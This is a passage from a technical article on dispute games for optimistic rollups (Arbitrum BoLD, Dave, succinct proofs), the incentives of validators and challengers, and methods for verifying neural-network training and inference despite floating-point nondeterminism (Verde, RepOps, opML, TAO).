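A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and the defender needs about 60 of them, so the attacker has to spend about 832 times the defender's budget. An attacker willing to spend the whole $10 billion it hopes to steal would lose to a defender with about $12 million. If the window lasted only a day, or 7,200 blocks, the defender would need about $84 million. Censoring a move costs far more in blocks built by the 2% or so of assemblers who follow Ethereum's default rules. Including them in the model lowers the estimate for a week to $5.6 million, but few volunteers have that much to spend on fees.

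### What makes the trace unique

Rollups make sure that all honest validators compute the same trace by fixing the transactions, the program and the machine in advance.

*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines a rollup's state as the result of taking a fixed starting state and applying the transactions on the base blockchain one at a time, in order. Under this definition, invalid transactions leave the state unchanged, so two validators who read the same list can't legitimately disagree about how to handle one.

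The list also has to be public. Some rollups save money by posting only a hash of each batch and leaving a committee to supply the contents. Capretto and colleagues warn that a dishonest committee could withhold the contents and help somebody post a false state that nobody could dispute. Without the contents, an honest validator couldn't produce a trace to compare with the false one. Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet avoid this by publishing all the data on Ethereum.

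Developers settle which program will be run by compiling the rollup's software into WASM or MIPS instructions and posting a commitment to the compiled program. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) explains that both Arbitrum and Optimism remove floating-point arithmetic from the instruction set. The developers also replace the parts of the software that read from a disk or network, since these could return different data on different machines. In the design described in Base's *Fault Proof*, the program requests each piece of outside data by its hash, so neither party can alter it.

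Arbitrum's *BoLD* says that once everything is fixed, "only one history is correct" for anyone running the standard software. Correct here means only that the compiled program produces that history. Ye and colleagues object that the referee enforces this program, not the rules the program is supposed to follow. A bug in the program therefore goes undisputed, as does a bug shared by all the servers in refereed delegation. In Specular, their own rollup, the referee executes Ethereum's instructions directly. Validators can then run software by different developers and still dispute each other's results, and the rollup stays safe if at least one of those programs is correct.

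Arbitrum's first version also had its own instruction set, and Kalodner and colleagues had criticised WASM because it doesn't guarantee small one-step proofs. The later switch to WASM let Arbitrum reuse Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, instead of maintaining separate software for an unusual machine. But the referee's verdict now depends on a large body of ordinary software and on the compiler that translates it.

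### How the games have fared in practice

There appears to be no published count of the disputes on Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet, or of their outcomes, although every move is public. Capretto and colleagues describe fraud proofs as a deterrent for use only in the worst case, so disputes may well be rare. If so, the deterrent may be working, but the code has also had little testing against real attacks. The open versions of these games are also fairly new. OP Mainnet had no fraud proofs until 2024, so its users had to trust the operators to post correct states, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*.

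One known fault arose from a difference between the software that validators normally run, which is built for speed, and the WASM version that the referee uses. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), a transaction on a test network revealed that the two allowed different stack depths. An honest validator might therefore have posted a state that differed from the one the referee's version produced. Arbitrum's Security Council, a group with emergency powers, upgraded the live rollups about two hours after the Foundation alerted it. The Foundation reported that no funds were at risk.

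On some other rollups, the game would not have run. L2BEAT found that the dispute program on Phala, a smaller rollup built with Optimism's software, crashes whenever anyone executes it, because Phala is missing from the program's list of supported rollups. L2BEAT also rates the fraud proofs on Zora, another such rollup, as not functional. A fault like this can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody starts a dispute.

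These faults lie in the program and its settings, which the argument that an honest party wins at bisection assumes are correct, so they don't undermine the argument itself. Capretto and colleagues note that a badly implemented game could reject correct results or make false ones impossible to challenge. As far as they knew in 2025, nobody had formally verified the fraud proofs of an optimistic rollup. They verified a simpler set of games of their own, using about 5,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

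In October 2026 Arbitrum One gained a safeguard against a faulty referee. If two parties start from the same state and claim different results for the same instruction, at most one of them can be right, so a referee that accepts both claims is faulty. According to L2BEAT, anyone who can show both claims passing the one-step proof can now pause the rollup. The safeguard would not detect a referee that consistently accepts the same wrong answer.

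### Who can override a verdict

Both rollups let a small group overrule the game. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 elected members, and any nine of them can replace the system's contracts immediately. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* describes a two-day grace period after a dispute, during which the council can intervene. The holders of Arbitrum's token elect the council and can vote to change its powers, but L2BEAT notes that nine members acting together could cancel such a decision before it took effect.

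The council used its powers in April 2026 to freeze about 30,766 ETH that a thief had taken from another project, KelpDAO. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced a contract on Ethereum, froze the money and restored the original contract in a single operation. The same power would let the council undo the result of a dispute over an assertion, although this case did not involve one.

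On OP Mainnet, the Security Council and the Optimism Foundation can together replace contracts immediately. The council also holds the Guardian role, which lets it blacklist an individual dispute game or change the type of game that counts for withdrawals. If it blacklists a game, every player gets its bonds back, including any player who lied. L2BEAT says it was elected to this council in 2025, so it is not a wholly independent observer.

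These powers protect users if a bug in the referee would otherwise let an attacker take their deposits, but users have to trust the people who hold the powers. L2BEAT still rates both rollups as passing its "walkaway test", which requires that users be able to withdraw their money even if the operators are malicious and the council has disappeared.

### The move to succinct proofs

Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet still used bisection in late 2026. L2BEAT lists several rollups that share their dispute programs, including Robinhood Chain and Plume, which share Arbitrum's, and Unichain and Ink, which share Optimism's. Other rollups have turned to succinct cryptographic proofs, which a single server produces and a contract checks.

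Succinct sells software that adds such proofs to rollups based on Optimism's code, and names Mantle and Phala as users. A rollup can prove every transaction, which leaves nothing to dispute, or produce a proof only when somebody objects. The second option keeps the challenge window but replaces the long exchange of moves with a single proof. Phala switched from succinct proofs to an optimistic game in January 2026 and switched back less than two weeks later. Base also seems to have stopped using bisection. In its current specification, the dispute game is a contract called AggregateVerifier, which handles proofs of checkpoints in the rollup's history.

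The main attraction of a rollup that proves everything is speed. Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unaligned Incentives* that a result becomes final as soon as the contract has checked its proof, so users don't have to wait out a challenge window. Such a rollup can also post less data, because nobody needs the full transactions to build a fraud proof.

A single proof is also harder to censor. By Berger and colleagues' formula, a defender who has to get only one move into 50,000 blocks needs a budget of $200,000, compared with $12 million for 60 moves. A rollup that waits for an objection would still have a reason to keep its window at about a week, because an attacker with enough control over Ethereum can block one move as easily as 60.

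In return, the rollup has to pay for the proofs and rely on more complicated software, which Chaliasos and colleagues consider harder to implement securely. They also found that an attacker could submit transactions that are cheap to send but take a lot of computation to prove. This could delay final results by more than eight hours, about 94 times the normal delay but still much less than a week.

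Like bisection, succinct proofs depend on a correct program. Succinct's software proves the execution of Kona, a program that computes the state of rollups built on Optimism's code, and OP Mainnet's bisection game now uses a version of Kona too. If Kona computes a wrong state, a proof can still correctly show that Kona computed it. According to L2BEAT, a bug in the part of Kona that reconstructs blocks from the data on Ethereum forced the operators of one rollup to update its proof system and settle a state by hand in December 2025. In September 2026 the same rollup's Guardian returned it to a game that only approved parties can play.

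## Disputes with many anonymous opponents, and who pays for checking

On a public blockchain, one person can open any number of accounts, and a contract that referees disputes can't detect which accounts have the same owner. Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack. An honest party still wins every two-party dispute it enters, but an attacker with a hundred accounts can force a hundred disputes, which must run one after another or all at once.

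Arbitrum's first live protocol let each party take part in only one dispute at a time. Arbitrum's developers later described how an attacker could exploit this rule to delay withdrawals. The attacker opens N accounts, posts a false assertion from one of them and stakes the other N − 1 on the correct assertion. If the attacker can influence the order of transactions on Ethereum, it can make the first account dispute all the others before it faces an honest party. The accounts staked on the correct assertion lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. Each side has about a week on its clock, so each dispute can last about two weeks. The total delay is roughly 2N weeks, at a cost of N stakes. With 50 accounts, the attacker could delay withdrawals for nearly two years.

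Holding all the disputes at once removes this delay but multiplies the work. Honest parties can't rely on one another, because anyone who backs the correct assertion might be working with the dishonest side and planning to lose. Each must stake and dispute separately, so 20 honest parties facing 100 dishonest ones would play 2,000 disputes. Arbitrum kept the slower arrangement, so before BoLD it let only approved validators take part.

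### BoLD

BoLD lets all honest parties share one defence. Because each party commits to its whole list of states beforehand, an attacker's accomplice who backs the correct assertion can't lose on purpose by giving a false midpoint. If the accomplice stops moving, anyone else who has run the program can make the next move. The honest parties therefore need only one stake in total for the correct assertion, however many there are.

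BoLD also runs the disputes against all false assertions at the same time. Arbitrum gives the limit on the total time as

2 × (C + D),

where C is the longest total time for which an attacker can keep honest moves off Ethereum, and D is the time an honest party needs for its moves when nobody interferes. With C at about a week and D at a few hours, a dispute ends within roughly two weeks, whether the attacker has one account or a million. If the attacker doesn't censor anyone, it takes about one week. The limit assumes that at least one honest party takes part, that Ethereum eventually processes every transaction correctly, and that the attacker's periods of censorship never add up to more than C.

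The honest side has to answer every false assertion, so its costs grow in proportion to their number. To limit these costs, BoLD makes false assertions expensive to post, but the live version also requires honest parties to stake more as a dispute goes deeper. It requires these extra stakes because it splits the search into three levels to reduce computing. In the BoLD paper's example of a computation with 2⁵⁵ instructions, a party using two levels hashes the state only once every 2²⁵ instructions (2³⁰ times), then 2²⁵ more times within the disputed stretch.

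Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) calculated in *Dave* that an attacker willing to lose 3 million ETH could force the honest side to put up about 462,000 ETH. This 6.5-to-1 ratio matches the ratio of the 3,600 ETH stake on an assertion to the 555 ETH stake for searching over chunks of instructions. According to Arbitrum's documentation, its developers chose the bonds so that an attacker would pay ten times the honest party's marginal costs. The honest side gets its money back after it wins, but it must have the money to put up first. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* points out that BoLD's guarantee covers only an honest party that still has resources left.

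### Dave

Nehab and his co-authors designed Dave, a tournament in which the honest side's costs barely grow with the number of opponents. As in BoLD, parties commit to whole traces, and anyone may defend any claim. In each round, the referee sorts the claims into groups of up to four and pairs each claim with every other in its group for a bisection game. The referee demotes any claim that doesn't win all its games and eliminates it after 21 demotions.

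Dave doesn't eliminate a claim after one loss because the referee can't tell whether defenders who miss a deadline are stalling or an attacker is blocking their messages. Each side has eight hours of grace per round, so an attacker has to censor the honest claim's defenders for eight hours to make them miss a deadline. The limit of 21 is the number of eight-hour periods in a week, so an attacker who can censor for only a week in total should run out of time before eliminating the honest claim.

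The referee groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. If the attacker could choose the pairings, it would sacrifice half its accounts to keep the other half's records clean, then do the same with the survivors. Each halving would take another 21 rounds.

Each round lasts 18 hours. The longest dispute that Nehab and colleagues found takes 22 days with 16 claims, 35 days with a million, and 43 days with four billion. A full week of censorship adds 15 days. An attacker with a million accounts would lose 3 million ETH in bonds, while the honest party would need about 10 ETH, with 3 ETH for its bond and 7 ETH for transaction fees.

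The day counts are less certain than the general pattern. Nehab and colleagues proved that for N claims, groups of G and a limit of K demotions, the number of rounds is always less than

13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N).

For a million claims, this allows 312 rounds, or 234 days. The lower figure of 35 days assumes that the attacker follows what appears to be its best strategy. A computer search found no better strategy in disputes of up to 4,096 claims with limits of 9 to 12 demotions, but nobody has proved that it is the best in general.

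The Dave paper compares what the honest side would need under different protocols if an attacker spent 3 million ETH. The delays apply if there is no censorship. The honest side recovers both its bond and its expenses.

| Protocol | Bond (ETH) | Expenses (ETH) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| The same team's 2022 tournament, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
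| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, replied on behalf of BoLD, which Shoup had helped to design. Dave needs only one level because its steps are large, covering many instructions each, and the referee checks the last one with a succinct cryptographic proof. BoLD could use the same technique, so Shoup considers one-level BoLD the fair comparison. Suppose the attacker has a budget of T, each assertion requires a bond of B, and defeating one false assertion costs P. The attacker can afford T/B false assertions, so the defender needs at most

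(T/B) × P + B.

This sum is smallest when B = √(TP), where it equals 2√(TP). With T at 3 million ETH and P at 1.3 ETH, the defender needs about 4,000 ETH, or about 1/750 of the attacker's budget. The defender's cost grows with the square root of the attacker's budget in one-level BoLD and with its logarithm in Dave.

Shoup's main objection to Dave is that delaying a result costs an attacker too little. Shoup calculates that, in a faster variant of Dave with ten-hour rounds, a single false claim with a 3 ETH bond delays the result by 1.75 days without any censorship. If a million ETH were waiting to leave Arbitrum and could otherwise earn 5% a year, that delay would cost its owners about 200 ETH. But when Shoup later used the average rate of withdrawals over a week, the cost was only 1.4 ETH, less than the bond. For a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, which had happened a couple of times in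 the previous 90 days, it was 24 ETH. A bond somewhat above 3 ETH would therefore cover most of the harm, but it would shut out some small participants.

Succinct proofs may make this choice less important. Shoup estimated in April 2025 that a defender facing many challengers could prove the whole assertion and would then never need more than about 1.8 ETH.

Neither BoLD nor Dave would work as designed on Bitcoin, because Bitcoin's contracts keep no record of earlier moves and so can't schedule disputes according to past results. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes a fixed schedule instead, in which the number of simultaneous disputes roughly doubles each round. The honest party pays for each round with its winnings from the one before. Disputes with a thousand challengers would take about ten rounds, and the honest party would never need a larger bond of its own.

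### Outbidding the honest party

BoLD and Dave both allow a fixed period of about a week for censorship. In the bidding contest that Berger and colleagues modelled, the attacker has to pay for censorship block by block.

Their formula for the budget this takes is exact, because each side has a winning strategy whenever its budget is large enough under the formula. Against a defender with a budget of D who needs N moves, the attacker can match every offer of D/N or less and let higher offers through. The defender can't afford N offers above D/N, so it runs out of either money or time unless the attacker runs out of money first.

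In this model, a single party assembles each block, accepts the higher bid and considers only the current block. The attacker sees every offer before responding, which favours the attack, and each block can include at most one of the defender's moves. Berger and colleagues also studied a change then under discussion for Ethereum, in which several parties could each put a transaction on the list for a block. An attacker would have to bribe all m parties, so its cost would rise almost m-fold.

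The estimate that a defence on Arbitrum takes 60 moves covers a single dispute. By the same formula, an attacker with $10 billion would have the advantage over any defender with less than $12 million. If false assertions from many accounts forced the honest side to make 600 moves, that threshold would rise to about $121 million. An attacker can therefore gain by combining many accounts with bribery, although it has to pay for the stakes as well as the bribes.

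### The verifier's dilemma

So far we have assumed that somebody runs the rollup's program and compares the result with each assertion. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) observes that even when checking is cheap, it is cheaper to assume that somebody else has done it, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, estimates that a node able to check a large rollup costs between $200 and $600 a month to run. A validator who also posts assertions on Arbitrum One has to lock up 3,600 ETH, which earns nothing while locked, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* acknowledges. At an annual return of 5%, the validator loses 180 ETH in income each year.

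A reward for catching fraud doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose checking an assertion costs $1 and catching a false one earns $10,000. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least one assertion in 10,000 is false. If the checkers are so reliable that nobody cheats, they lose $1 on every check and have a reason to stop. Once enough of them stop, cheating becomes profitable again.

Adding validators can make fraud more likely to go unchecked, because each leaves the work to the others, and this can outweigh the larger number of potential checkers. Suppose fraud is certain, each validator would lose $1,000 if it went unnoticed, and checking costs $10. A validator is then indifferent between checking and not checking when there is a 1% chance that none of the others check. With two validators, each skips the check 1% of the time, so both skip it once in 10,000 cases. With ten, each skips it about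 60% of the time, and nobody checks in about 0.6% of cases. With a hundred, nobody checks in close to 1% of cases.

### Forced errors and paid disagreement

Teutsch and Reitwießner's proposal for verifying computations on blockchains, known as Truebit, makes up for the shortage of fraud by forcing errors. At random times, the protocol requires the party that did the computation to submit a wrong answer, and doesn't punish it for doing so. Checkers don't know when these errors will occur, and those who catch one share a large jackpot. If one answer in a thousand is a forced error and checking costs $1, a lone checker breaks even with a jackpot of $1,000, even if nobody cheats voluntarily.

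The system needs a source of money for the jackpots, and it has to stop whoever submits a forced error from alerting a checking account they also control. Kong and colleagues object that rational participants in Truebit would neglect the task and, with a small probability, report random answers. Their summary of Truebit covers its rewards and deposits but not its forced errors, so the objection may not apply to the full design.

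Kong and colleagues propose a different scheme, the *minimal refereed mechanism*. A client gives the same program to two parties, Alice and Bob, who each privately report the answer, the number of steps and a commitment to the entire computation. If their reports match, the client pays each of them for the work plus a small profit. If the reports differ, the client settles the dispute by bisection and pays the winner more than twice as much and the loser nothing.

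Suppose running the program costs 100, defending the result in a dispute costs 1, and the profit is 20. If their reports match, Alice and Bob earn 120 each. If there is a dispute, the winner earns 2 × 101 + 2 × 20 = 242. If Alice and Bob agree to submit the same made-up report, each gets 120 for no work. But Alice could secretly run the program, report the truth and win the dispute, which would leave her with at least 242 − 101 = 141. Bob could do the same, so neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

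Kong and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium (a situation in which neither party could gain by changing its strategy alone) both parties compute honestly. The client therefore pays for two runs and never has to settle a dispute. Instead of assuming that at least one party is honest, as the original refereed delegation does, the scheme assumes that both want to maximise their earnings, that the client knows what the work costs, and that Alice and Bob can't make a binding agreement to share their payments. The last assumption is hard to guarantee on an open network, where Alice and Bob may be two accounts with one owner. The owner could submit the same made-up report twice and collect 240 without running anything.

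### Testing whether validators pay attention

A rollup could also test its validators directly. In Lee's randomised attention test, after someone posts a new state, the contract occasionally picks one validator, which must quickly supply the two hashes just below the root of that state's Merkle tree. A validator that has executed the transactions should know these hashes, which can't be worked out from the root alone. A validator that doesn't answer pays a penalty.

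If N validators are equally likely to be picked, a test takes place with probability p, and failing one costs F, then a validator does better by checking whenever the cost of checking is at most

p × F / N.

Lee assumes that checking costs each validator $600 a month, or about 14 cents for every ten minutes. With ten validators and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of ten-minute periods is enough to make checking worthwhile. Each validator can then expect a test about once every 25 days, and not checking for that long would save roughly the amount of the penalty. This incentive works even if the proposer never cheats, and even if a cheating proposer can prevent tests of its own false states.

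Lee assumes that all validators have the same costs, that anyone who checks notices every fraud, and that the dispute game always reaches the right verdict. The test also doesn't show that the validator did the work itself, because one validator could easily send the two hashes, which take up only 64 bytes, to another.

Some newer schemes pay accounts that prove they have executed the transactions. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, found that such payments may attract many accounts but few independent operators. An operator that has executed the transactions once can claim rewards through any number of accounts. Suppose that running a node costs c and each extra account costs d. If the total reward never falls as accounts join, the number A of independent operators with one account each can't exceed

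1 + 2d/c.

When an extra account is cheap, an existing operator can capture more of the reward by opening one than a newcomer can by setting up a node. Anchuri and colleagues measured this cost on Arbitrum One under TRACE, a scheme in which every account has to compute its own proof. An extra account cost $0.91 an hour, and at that cost the rewards could support at most two independent operators. Making the proofs cover a record 16 times as long would raise the cost of each account and allow up to 29 operators. The rollup could instead reduce the total reward once the number of accounts passes a threshold, which would allow 30 operators without lengthening the record.

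In Proof of Diligence, an earlier scheme, one operator's accounts can share nearly all the work, so the designers can't raise the cost of an extra account in this way. Both schemes also assume that an operator who hasn't executed the transactions can't get the necessary data from one who has. TRACE's justification is that sending the data would cost more than the expected reward.

### Rewards that don't reach honest challengers

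Even a validator that catches a fraud may earn very little. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) considers a proposer who posts a false state, sees an honest challenge and quickly challenges the same state from a second account. If the second account wins first, the proposer collects the reward meant for honest challengers. With a deposit of 100 ETH and a reward of 90% of the deposit, the proposer loses only 10 ETH.

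A proposer without a second account could auction the right to win first. Validators who know that everyone but the winner gets nothing will bid close to the full reward. Lee calculates the proposer's expected loss as

(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1),

where D is the deposit, α is the fraction that goes to the winner, n is the number of bidders, and μ is the range of values they place on winning. With D = 100, α = 0.9, μ = 2 and nine bidders, the proposer loses 10.4 ETH. The winning challenger keeps about 0.2 ETH, from which it still has to pay the cost of taking part. A higher reward or more competition leaves the proposer with a smaller loss, the opposite of what the reward is for.

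The false state still fails in both cases, so the attack doesn't defeat bisection. But it makes failed attempts cheap and gives honest validators less reason to be ready for the next one. The attack depends on a winner-takes-all reward and on the proposer's ability to decide which dispute finishes first. Lee suggests holding the reward until all disputes over a state have ended, or having validators commit secretly to their challenges before revealing them. If the reward is held, others may still copy a challenge they see waiting to enter a block, while secret commitments require extra transactions.

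Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, examined whether any reward rule could solve the problem. The rule had to ensure both that an honest challenger shouldn't expect to lose money and that a cheating proposer and its accomplices would lose at least a chosen fraction of the deposit.

If only one challenger can win the reward, the outcome depends on who decides the order of challenges. When the proposer sells first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone because its payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers then never win and lose what they spent on checking. When the party that assembles the block sells first place, competition raises the price until the winner can't recover the cost of checking. A random order can work, but with N challengers the reward must be at least N times the cost of finding the fraud,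 plus the cost of one dispute. If finding the fraud costs $100 and a dispute costs $1,000, a reward of $9,000 supports up to 80 challengers, beyond which each can expect to lose money.

If all successful challengers share the reward equally, being first brings no advantage, so the protocol can both cover challengers' costs and penalize the cheating side. Suppose ten challengers each have costs of $1,000, the deposit is $100,000, and four of the ten are the cheater's accomplices. The protocol has to pay out at least 10% of the deposit to cover everyone's costs. It can pay out at most 50% if the cheating side is to lose at least 80% of the deposit, because four tenths of the payout returns to the accomplices. Any fraction between 10% and 50% therefore works, provided that the protocol burns the rest. The deposit still has to grow with the number of challengers, because it has to cover all their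 costs.

These results assume that fewer than half the challengers are accomplices, that costs have a known upper limit, and that an honest challenge always exposes the fraud. The model has one stage, while real dispute games have many. It also assumes that a fraud has occurred. If there is no fraud, a challenger loses its costs under every rule in the paper, so even a well-designed reward does not remove the verifier's dilemma.

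Lee and colleagues classify BoLD and Dave as single-winner designs because both protocols reject duplicate claims. This lets honest parties share one defence, but those who arrive later have no claim of their own to be rewarded for. Nehab and colleagues suggest giving tokens to everyone who makes a useful move for a claim. Those who defended the correct claim could later exchange their tokens for a share of the confiscated bonds. They warn that a simple version would let others copy a pending move and take the credit.

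### What "one honest party" means

BoLD and Dave ensure that the correct result stands if one honest party runs the program, notices a false assertion and can pay for its moves, and if the protocols' assumptions about Ethereum hold. The BoLD paper lists the honest party's existence as an assumption, alongside the assumption that Ethereum works. Nehab and colleagues point out that an honest person without money can't complete the defence, so they define one honest player as a unit of resources spent on defending the correct result. On this definition, a protocol that requires a defender to have millions of dollars needs many honest players, even if one company supplies all the money.

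The incentive schemes could make the assumption more plausible, but they don't prove it. Lee's test gives validators a reason to check only if they respond to penalties as the model predicts and don't share answers. The scheme from Kong and colleagues needs two parties who are really separate. On Arbitrum One, service fees are meant to compensate honest parties that post assertions, but a validator that only checks typically earns nothing when every assertion is correct. Some will check anyway because they have money on the rollup or run a business that depends on it, but no proof establishes how many there are or whether any of them is checking at a given moment.

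## Disputes over neural-network training and inference

The disputes so far rely on honest parties computing identical traces. Rollup developers ensure this partly by removing floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions and very large numbers. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such arithmetic. A network applies a long series of *operators*, mostly matrix multiplications, to its input, using up to billions of learned numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and inference uses the finished network to produce outputs. Two honest servers can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different numbers.

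### Why honest machines disagree

A floating-point number keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, so a computer rounds after almost every addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

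In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, and rounding removes it.

Suppose server A adds in the first order and server B in the second, and both are honest. Their traces match up to this sum and differ after it, so bisection can lead the referee to the sum. The referee must also add in some order. If it uses A's order, it gets 0 and rejects B's honest result, even though B's total is the exact one.

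A dishonest server could exploit this. Suppose A uses the referee's order but falsifies a later step. A search for the first difference between the traces still stops at the sum, where the referee rejects B. The client then accepts A's false result, so having one honest server no longer guarantees a correct result.

Neural networks compute many such sums, because each entry of a matrix product may be the total of thousands of smaller products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among many small units that work at the same time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the resulting differences to both hardware and software. Each generation of NVIDIA chips is wired differently for adding small groups of numbers. Software then combines the groups in a way that depends on the sizes of the matrices, which depend on how many users' requests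 the server is processing together. One user's result can therefore change when other users send requests at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason that language models answer identical requests differently even when they always output the most probable next word, an argument that Willison (2025) found convincing.

Cankaya found that random timing, with parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order, affected only a few routines for compressed weights, though many engineers had blamed it for differences between runs. Otherwise, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. Updating NVIDIA's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 alone changed a network's internal values by 1–5%.

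The order of additions is usually fixed for a given setup, so a system can make every machine use the same order, or record the setup and reproduce it later. It can also allow small differences between results.

### Verde

Verde, Arun and colleagues' system for disputes over machine-learning programs, makes every machine perform operations in the same order. The client specifies the initial weights, training data and settings, and two or more servers train the network. The training state consists of the weights and some running averages that the training algorithm keeps. In each training step, a server runs the network on a batch of examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights.

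Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, so the servers hash it only at a limited number of saved checkpoints. Suppose training such a model takes 8,000 steps and each server saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. If the final weights differ, both servers send the referee all 20 hashes, and it finds the first stretch of 400 steps that ends in a disagreement. The servers rerun that stretch with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the disputed 20 steps and hash the state after each one. Each server repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the training. With 100 checkpoints, the repeated work falls to about 1%, but storing them takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

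One training step is still too much work for the referee, so Verde next narrows the dispute to one operator. The operators form a graph, in which the outputs of some are the inputs of others, and the servers list them in a fixed order. For each operator, a server records the operation, the source of its inputs, and hashes of its input and output arrays. The checkpoint hash from the earlier search is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a server can't rewrite them during the dispute. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first record that differs.

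If the servers disagree about which operator belongs at that point, the referee checks the client's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier record or checkpoint that both servers accept. The referee has to compute something only if the servers agree on the operator and its inputs but report different outputs. It then runs that operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model.

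This is still far more work than executing one processor instruction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a referee that must multiply large matrices isn't directly suitable for a smart contract, and Ethereum has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. Verde is better suited to using the client's own computer as the referee.

### Reproducible operators and their cost

Verde's verdicts are reliable only if honest servers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues also wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. When a GPU multiplies matrices with RepOps, it may compute the entries of the result in any order or all at once, but it must add the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order. In the three-number example, if both A and B had to add from left to right, they would both get 0, which is less accurate than 0.1 but leaves nothing to dispute.

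Limiting parallel work in this way slows the GPU down. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps took than the standard software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
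| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two servers that train the 1-billion-weight model on A100s would together use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. That is still far below the factor of at least 10,000 for a cryptographic proof. But RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per server, while developers often use 16-bit formats and split large models across many GPUs. The measurements therefore don't show how much computation a dispute over one of today's largest training runs would take.

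Other developers have worked on reducing the overhead of reproducibility. Thinking Machines Lab released operators whose results don't depend on the number of simultaneous requests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of throughput at about 61.5% for the first version and 34% after another team improved it. Cankaya puts it at about 20% for the original work, and reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, claims minimal overhead for a similar set of operators. These operators alone don't ensure identical results on different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for a network's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by matrices of weights.

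Cankaya's approach leaves the operators unchanged and records the setup. An emulator running on ordinary processors reproduces the GPU's rounding. In a test on one part of a 4-billion-weight language model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. A referee with this emulator could check B's sum in B's own order. However, two honest servers with different GPUs would get different results, each correct for its own setup, so the client would have to specify one setup in advance. The emulator also covers only inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Training more often uses routines that add numbers in the order they arrive, and a record of the setup is not enough to replay them.

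### opML

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) presents a dispute game for neural networks with a smart contract as the referee. It replaces most floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of some small unit. Adding these gives the same total in any order, so machines that work in parallel get the same result. The conversion slightly reduces the model's accuracy. A software library handles any remaining floating-point numbers identically on every machine.

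Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 whole numbers on Ethereum would take over 3 billion gas, about a hundred times the 30-million-gas block limit. The contract therefore can't check a whole operator the way Verde's referee does. In opML, the parties first bisect the graph of operators, which they can run on GPUs. They then translate only the disputed operator into instructions for a simulated MIPS processor, and bisect those until one instruction is left. If a network had 1,000 operators of a billion instructions each, they would search a trace of a billion instructions instead of the trillion they would get by translating the whole network.

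The simulated processor has at most 4 GB of memory, but a language model with 7 billion weights can take up about 26 GB. The program therefore keeps only hashes of most of the data and loads each piece when an instruction needs it.

### Accepting small differences

Reproducible operators and fixed-point numbers both require servers to give up the standard, faster software. *EigenAI* (2026) defends exact reproducibility because without it a simple equality check could no longer settle disputes. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead lets servers use ordinary 32-bit GPU software and accepts results that differ by no more than rounding could explain.

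In TAO, a model's owner commits to its weights, its operator graph and an error limit for each operator. A server called the proposer posts a result, and a challenger who reruns the model disputes it only if the difference exceeds the limit. The proposer then splits the graph into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose outputs are outside the limits. They repeat this until one operator is left.

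Bisection relies on the fact that, with exact arithmetic, a false result requires at least one wrong step. Tolerances weaken this logic because the result can be badly wrong even when every step's error is within its limit. For example, a thousand steps that each add an allowed error of 0.001 can together shift the result by 1, and the referee would find no step to reject. Yao and colleagues don't prove that this can't happen in a neural network, so the security of TAO depends on how tight the limits are and how well they hold up in tests.

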